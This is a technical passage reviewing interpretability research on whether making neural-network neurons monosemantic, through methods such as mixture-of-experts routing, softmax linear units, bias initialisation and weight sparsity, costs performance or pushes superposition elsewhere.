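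Superposition helps in a dense layer because the layer evaluates its neurons far more often than most features are active. These two frequencies are closer in mixture-of-experts models, so Elhage and colleagues expected such models to have less superposition. They also did a preliminary test comparing how much different arrangements reduce the loss relative to how often their neurons are active. Superposition was not optimal by this measure, although it became as good as dedicated dimensions in the limit. Shi and colleagues point out that Elhage and colleagues reported neither a protocol nor numbers for this test.

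The assumptions behind the idealised network are probably too optimistic, a point also made in the original report. A network usually has to compute a neuron's input to determine whether the neuron will be active. A router avoids this by switching whole experts on or off, but then features that occur together have to fit into experts that run together. Inactive experts also take up memory.

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) describes a construction that avoids superposition but can require a very large number of experts. If at most *a* features are active at once, a network can have a separate expert for every possible set of *a* features, with at least *a* dimensions in each expert. The router picks the expert that matches the input, and that expert represents its features without superposition. For 100 features with at most five active,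 this takes about 75 million experts.

### Does equal cost give equal performance?

Having enough compute for more neurons does not guarantee that a monosemantic network will perform as well as an unrestricted one. For a fixed architecture, the networks with only monosemantic neurons are a subset of all the networks that training could produce. Their lowest loss can't be below the lowest loss overall, and it matches that loss only if one of the best networks is monosemantic. A mixture-of-experts model with the same amount of computation has a different architecture, so this comparison doesn't apply to it. Measurements are needed to determine whether it does better or worse than the dense model.

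Chaudhari and colleagues made such measurements in toy models. They adapted the basic toy model so that each expert has its own matrix W and a router selects which experts reconstruct the input. With 100 equally important features, they compared a dense model with 20 dimensions to three mixtures with the same total number of dimensions:

| Model | Dimensions in total | Dimensions used per input |
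|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20 | 20 |
| 4 experts, 1 active | 20 | 5 |
| 10 experts, 2 active | 20 | 4 |
| 20 experts, 5 active | 20 | 5 |

The dense model had the most features per dimension, and the number fell as the number of experts rose. But it also had the lowest loss at every level of sparsity. The gap was about 0.03 to 0.08 and shrank with more experts. The mixture-of-experts models therefore performed somewhat worse in this comparison, although Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that such models may be more interpretable without sacrificing performance.

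The gap probably arose because the mixtures represented fewer features. According to the paper, they tended to stop at about as many features as they had dimensions, whereas the dense model used superposition to represent more. If so, the mixtures reduced superposition largely by leaving features out, which raised their error.

This comparison gives the two kinds of model equal memory but not equal computation, so it does not settle the computation-budget argument. The mixtures used only a quarter or a fifth as many dimensions per input. A second set of experiments comes closer to testing the argument, because it kept the number of active dimensions fixed while adding experts, which increased the total number of dimensions. As experts were added, the average loss fell and the features tended to be less superposed. However, these models had only two or three features, and some of the mixtures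 had as many dimensions in total as features.

Two other simplifications limit what the toy models can show. The router receives the full input with all its features separate, while a language model's router receives a residual stream that may itself be in superposition. As in the basic toy model, the hidden layers have no neurons in the strict sense. Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean less superposed and did not require features to line up with individual neurons.

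The number of parameters may also be limited. Adding neurons to a dense layer adds weights, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, reports that wider layers reduced polysemanticity in toy models but required more computation. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025), Kong, Subramanian and colleagues split each neuron into several, each of which kept a separate part of the original's inputs. They then removed the smallest weights to keep the total number of nonzero weights the same.

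One of their small networks had to recognise whether an input satisfied at least one of eight clauses, each of which required four particular inputs to be 1. The original network reached 78.7% accuracy. Splitting its eight neurons into 16 and continuing the training raised accuracy to 88.7% when the split was random and 99.4% when it kept each clause's inputs together. In further tests, splitting neurons increased the features' total capacity, and larger increases were associated with larger gains in accuracy.

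Eight neurons would have been enough to give each of the eight clauses its own neuron, so the first result may partly reflect how hard the original network was to train. Other tests did have too few neurons. When the network had eight neurons before splitting, the benefit of splitting grew as the number of clauses rose to about 16, then levelled off. The benefit generally shrank when the original network was wider, and image classifiers showed the same pattern. Extra neurons alone did not explain the improvement, because networks with the same number of neurons and weights generally did worse when the split neurons shared inputs.

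Kong and colleagues show that a network can sometimes have less interference and higher accuracy without adding weights. But their neurons became less polysemantic without becoming strictly monosemantic, and the networks were small. Adding neurons also adds activations to compute and store, and any gain in speed depends on hardware and software that handle sparse weights well.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that neurons in trained mixture-of-experts language models are significantly less polysemantic than those in dense models. This fits Elhage and colleagues' prediction, but the association alone does not show whether the two kinds of model represent the same features or perform equally well with the same amount of computation.

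Experts in real models also don't divide the space as cleanly as the toy models suggest. In the toy mixtures with one active expert, features in different experts cannot interfere with each other. But *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (Tian, Xu and Li, 2026) found that the subspaces used by different experts overlapped substantially in all six architectures it studied. Despite this overlap, the experts that the router selected accounted for a token's representation better than comparable alternatives did. Adding experts therefore doesn't simply add separate, perpendicular dimensions. Even if each expert's neurons are close to monosemantic, the experts' outputs can overlap in the residual stream.

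## What happened when networks were pushed towards monosemantic neurons?

Researchers have made neurons more monosemantic in several ways, sometimes without raising the loss. Few of the experiments measured whether features then became more compressed elsewhere, so that is much less clear. A full test has to report what the researchers constrained, how many neurons became monosemantic, how the loss changed and how tightly the rest of the network packs its features. Barez and colleagues call this work interpretability-by-design, because it changes the network instead of decomposing its activations after training.

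### Softmax linear units

The largest experiment changed the activation function of language models. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, a paper that came out shortly before the toy models, replaced the usual function in the MLP layers, the GeLU. A GeLU computes each neuron's output from that neuron's input alone. In a softmax linear unit, or SoLU, the neurons of a layer compete:

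SoLU(x)_i = x_i · exp(x_i) / Σ_j exp(x_j)

The fractions exp(x_i) / Σ_j exp(x_j) add up to 1 across the layer, and a neuron with a large input takes most of the total. It keeps most of its value and pushes the others towards zero. Consider a layer of eight neurons and two features. The first feature sets one neuron to 4, and the second sets four other neurons to 2 each, so the two input vectors have the same length:

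| Active feature | First feature's neuron after SoLU | Each of the second feature's neurons after SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 3.5 | 0 |
| Second only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Both | 2.5 | 0.17 |

The feature on a single neuron barely changes, while the one spread over four neurons shrinks to less than a quarter of its size. This creates pressure during training to align features with individual neurons.

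On its own, the SoLU made neurons look much more interpretable but greatly reduced performance. The models did about as well as ordinary ones 30–50% smaller, and the reduction was greater for larger models. Adding a LayerNorm after the SoLU restored performance. A LayerNorm subtracts the average of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation. With it, models of up to about 50 billion parameters matched ordinary models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size. Results on most other tests were also similar, though the SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

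To find out how many neurons had a clear meaning, three of the researchers rated 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, typically looking at 20 passages of text that strongly activated it. They marked a neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

| Model size | Interpretable neurons, ordinary model | Interpretable neurons, SoLU with LayerNorm |
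|---|---|---|
| 1, 16, 24 and 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The gap of about 25 percentage points in the four smaller model sizes is too large and consistent to be chance. In the 64-layer model, the gap is about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the largest model's neurons may represent more sophisticated concepts, which are harder to recognise in two minutes. Alternatively, SoLU may work differently in very deep networks.

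A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the other two. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the LayerNorm, though 60 neurons are too few to tell how much.

The ratings do not show how many neurons were monosemantic, because the raters saw only strong activations. A neuron's strongest activations can share one meaning while its weaker ones have several. In a caveat added later, the researchers wrote that they had become more pessimistic about this measure. It is especially unreliable for a design that favours clean strong activations.

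### Features in the small activations

The LayerNorm complicates the result because it can undo what the SoLU does. The sum in the SoLU's denominator is the same for every neuron in the layer, and a LayerNorm cancels any factor that all neurons share:

LayerNorm(SoLU(x)) = LayerNorm(x · exp(x))

In the eight-neuron example, when only the second feature is active, the LayerNorm outputs +1 on its four neurons and −1 on the others, just as it would if the SoLU had not shrunk the feature. When the first feature is also active, the difference between the second feature's neurons and the inactive ones falls from 2 to about 0.2.

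Elhage and colleagues suspect that SoLU models have two tiers of features. Features aligned with a neuron dominate whenever they are present, while features spread over many neurons have a large effect only when no aligned feature is active. Anyone who looks only at the activations before the LayerNorm could easily miss the spread-out features.

To check this, they compared the texts that activated a neuron at different strengths, before and after the LayerNorm. For neurons that seemed interpretable, many more of the texts were unrelated to the neuron's apparent meaning after the LayerNorm than before it, especially among the weak activations. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right", and found the same pattern. This check was informal and covered only one neuron, and the researcher knew which examples came from after the LayerNorm.

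The researchers read the results as evidence that there is "no free lunch". On this view, language models need superposition to perform well, so SoLU reveals some features only by hiding others. Performance fell when superposition became harder and recovered when the LayerNorm made it possible again. They call this evidence circumstantial. A simpler possible explanation for the recovery is that the LayerNorm helped only by correcting the scale of the activations and making training easier, which is why they originally added it.

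If the hidden features exist, "elsewhere" here means the same layer of neurons at lower levels of activation. But the researchers did not count the features in either tier or in the ordinary models, so the experiment cannot show whether the hidden features were packed more tightly than before or had been spread over many neurons all along.

### Penalties and attacks in the basic toy model

An L1 penalty removed superposition from the basic toy model but increased its loss. The model has only one hidden layer, so features dropped from that layer could not be compressed into another and instead added to the error.

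The model's designers also tried adversarial training. The connection with superposition follows from the formula for capacity. If directions have length 1, the reading of feature i before the bias and the ReLU is

Σ_j (w_i · w_j) x_j

An attacker who can change the input by a total length of ε shifts this reading the most by changing each x_j in proportion to w_i · w_j. This shifts the reading by ε times the square root of Σ_j (w_i · w_j)². For directions of length 1, that sum equals 1/C_i, so the attack causes a squared error of ε²/C_i. The error is ε² for a feature with a dedicated dimension and 2ε² for one in an antipodal pair. This fits the observation that the toy models' vulnerability closely tracked their number of features per dimension.

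Training on such attacks, each aimed at a randomly chosen feature, reduced superposition. But removing it completely required attacks about 80% as large as the input, eight times the size used to measure vulnerability. A likely reason is that the extra error from features sharing dimensions grows with the square of the attack size, ε, so a small attack adds less error than dropping a useful feature would. The researchers did not pursue this approach, partly because adversarial training takes a lot of compute. In larger networks, adversarial training sometimes increased the effective number of features instead.

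### Equal loss with very different neurons

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, by Adam Jermyn, Nicholas Schiefer and Evan Hubinger, studied a model with neurons in its hidden layer, which the basic toy model lacks. A fixed random projection first compresses 512 features into 64 dimensions. The model multiplies this compressed input by a weight matrix, adds a bias and applies a ReLU in each of its k neurons. A second matrix turns the neurons' activations into estimates of the 512 features. Each feature is active with probability 1/64, so about eight are active at once.

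The experiment tests whether a layer with enough neurons can produce monosemantic neurons from a compressed input, and how this affects the loss. It could not have detected a rise in compression in the input, because training cannot change the projection, which packs eight features into each dimension.

To classify the neurons, the researchers activated each feature on its own at full strength. They called a neuron monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response.

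In the first experiment, the models had 1,024 neurons and differed only in learning rate. All reached practically the same loss, but a higher learning rate produced many more monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. The remaining four had neurons that fell just short of the threshold. At low rates, many neurons responded to most of the features.

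The researchers think these solutions are separate minima of the loss, with no path of equal loss connecting them. If there were such a path, they would expect the number of monosemantic neurons to keep changing after the loss levelled off.

The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which help them ignore interference. A weak signal for a feature in the compressed input probably comes from other active features whose directions overlap with it. In one model, the monosemantic neurons therefore gave no output until a feature reached about 0.4 of its full strength. This threshold was about 0.3 in a model whose features were a quarter as frequent. A second neuron for the same feature lets the model estimate strong values more accurately.

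This suggested a way to produce monosemantic neurons on purpose. The researchers started all the biases near −1, so that no neuron was active at first. Without active neurons there is no gradient, so they let the biases shrink slowly towards zero until neurons began to respond. They turned this decay off for the second half of training, so the models finished training on the original loss alone. The models became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with a loss comparable to that of the earlier models.

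### The neurons that stayed polysemantic

Even these models kept 65 highly polysemantic neurons, one more than their 64 input dimensions. Models with 32 input dimensions had 33 such neurons, and those with 128 had 130. Each of these neurons responded to most of the features. Together they passed on a faint copy of the compressed input, which added roughly 0.09 to 0.16 of each active feature's value to that feature's output.

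This small addition probably improves the estimates, because a weak signal might still be a real feature and the best guess is therefore slightly above zero. A linear copy of a 64-dimensional input has rank at most 64, so more neurons of this kind would add little. The researchers could not explain why there was usually one extra. These neurons are polysemantic even though the layer has twice as many neurons as features, so a shortage of neurons cannot be why they are polysemantic.

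The effect of monosemanticity on the loss depended on the number of neurons:

| Neurons | Loss with negative initial biases, compared with biases that start near zero |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | No visible difference |
| 256, 384 and 512 | Slightly higher |
| More than 512 | Lower |

The last two rows are what we would expect from capacity pressure. With 256 or 384 neurons for 512 features, the more monosemantic models did slightly worse, and with more neurons than features they did better. The researchers tentatively suggest that polysemanticity is how a model compensates for having too few neurons. Elsewhere, they write that making neurons more monosemantic does not hurt performance even when neurons are scarce, which is true of the first row but not the second. They did not measure whether the features without a neuron of their own became more tightly packed in the narrower models.

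Each extra neuron needs 64 incoming weights and 512 outgoing ones, so going from 512 neurons to 1,024 doubles the computation. The researchers tried to offset this by keeping only a random selection of connections, but the loss rose so much that narrower, fully connected models did better with the same amount of computation. Kong and colleagues later had more success by splitting each neuron into several sparser ones while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed.

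The number of monosemantic neurons also depended on how sparse the features were. It began to fall when about 16 features were active at once, and almost none were left at about 128. When roughly as many features are active as the input has dimensions (64), the input no longer contains enough information to recover the features exactly, however the neurons are arranged. A layer can have monosemantic neurons while its input is in superposition, but only if the features can still be decoded from that input.

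The main findings held when features had unequal frequencies and when the models used GeLU neurons. In a task that required computing absolute values, the more monosemantic models had a lower loss, although negative initial biases alone did not reliably produce such models. SoLU neurons behaved so differently in a trial that the researchers abandoned it.

Other studies disagree about whether monosemantic neurons help or harm performance. *Unboxing the Black Box* cites work by Wang and colleagues in which reducing monosemanticity improved performance, and work by Yan and colleagues in which monosemanticity increased with a model's capacity. Both could be right, since the results at different widths suggest that monosemantic neurons may harm performance when neurons are scarce and help when they are plentiful. But nobody has shown that this explains the difference between the two studies.

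### Setting most weights to zero

More recent work has constrained weights. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand in their sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few channels, or coordinates, of the residual stream, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept over many channels. They also limited activations, keeping only the largest quarter at each point where they applied the limit.

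For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit, or part of the model, that could perform it. When sparse and dense models had equal loss on the training data, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark needed only nine connections. One neuron detected quotation marks, a second distinguished single from double ones, and an attention head carried the answer to the end of the string.

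Gao and colleagues did not count monosemantic neurons. Some parts of this circuit had the same meaning throughout the training data, but others did not. In harder tasks, concepts were often spread over several neurons or channels that also did other things, though much less so than in dense models. This may be because a little superposition across small groups of neurons is advantageous, or because the models were too narrow. Their widths were in the thousands, whereas sparse autoencoders can have millions of entries.

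For a fixed total number of parameters, making the weights sparser produced smaller circuits but raised the loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed reduced both circuit size and loss. This is consistent with the toy-model finding that monosemanticity is easier to achieve with more neurons. The sparse models still needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

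The closest they came to measuring compression elsewhere was the kurtosis of the residual stream's activations, which rose as the weights became sparser. If a channel adds up k independent features with equal variance and kurtosis κ, its own kurtosis is

3 + (κ − 3)/k

Mixing more features in a channel brings its kurtosis closer to 3, the value for a normal distribution, so the rise in kurtosis suggests that fewer features shared each channel. But features can line up with channels without changing how many features the residual stream holds per dimension. Kurtosis would also rise if the model dropped its more common features and kept the rare ones, so it does not measure compression.

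A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers could be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models. This supports the claim that sparse models are easier to interpret, but it doesn't show how many features they represent.

### Measuring neurons and features together

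A few experiments measured both the neurons and the wider representation. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) studied vision transformers in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*. They placed the output units of each attention layer on a grid and penalised differences between the weights of neighbouring units. They wanted to bring units with related functions together and make the network easier to interpret.

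The neurons did not become more monosemantic. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average selectivity for image classes was 0.234 without the penalty and 0.236 with the strongest penalty. Accuracy fell from 61.2% to 59.6%. However, the number of entries a sparse autoencoder used at a time fell by 11%, from 1,274 to 1,134. Ranka and colleagues treat this drop as suggestive evidence of less superposition, but caution that differences in accuracy could account for much of it.

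There are further reasons to doubt that interpretation. In a larger rerun, about 1,300 of the dictionary's 1,536 entries were active at once in the networks without the penalty. That is hardly sparse, so the entries are poor stand-ins for features. With the penalty, the representation also became narrower, and the number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of its variance fell by 15%, from 167 to 142. Active entries per dimension, counted this way, therefore rose slightly, from 7.6 to 8.0.

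The experiment did not increase the number of monosemantic neurons, so it can't show how they affect the rest of a network. It does show that a measure of the neurons can stay flat while a measure of the representation changes, so neither measure can replace the other.

The toy mixture-of-experts models of Chaudhari and colleagues are more informative because their features are known. In one example, a dense model with six dimensions and a mixture of three experts with two dimensions each had to reconstruct 20 features of declining importance, each active 10% of the time. The dense model represented ten features, or about 1.7 per dimension, and the mixture represented eight, or about 1.3 per dimension.

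As in the larger comparison with 100 features, networks with less superposition represented fewer features rather than packing them more tightly in another part of the network.

The router's starting weights affected how many features became monosemantic, which here means free of overlap with others in the same expert. Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 models, each with 100 features and ten experts of ten dimensions. With ordinary random starting weights, the 1,000 experts had 706 monosemantic features in total. When the router instead began by assigning each expert its own set of features, they had 1,014, which is still only about one per ten-dimensional expert on average. In this experiment, the researchers recorded how often the router used each expert, but not how the change affected the loss or the packing of the other features.

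Some language model designs include a similar preference. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) proposes a router that favours experts with more interpretable activations. Testing whether such a model compresses features elsewhere is harder than in a toy model, because the language model's features are unknown. Features missing from one layer's neurons could be in the residual stream, in another layer or absent from the model.
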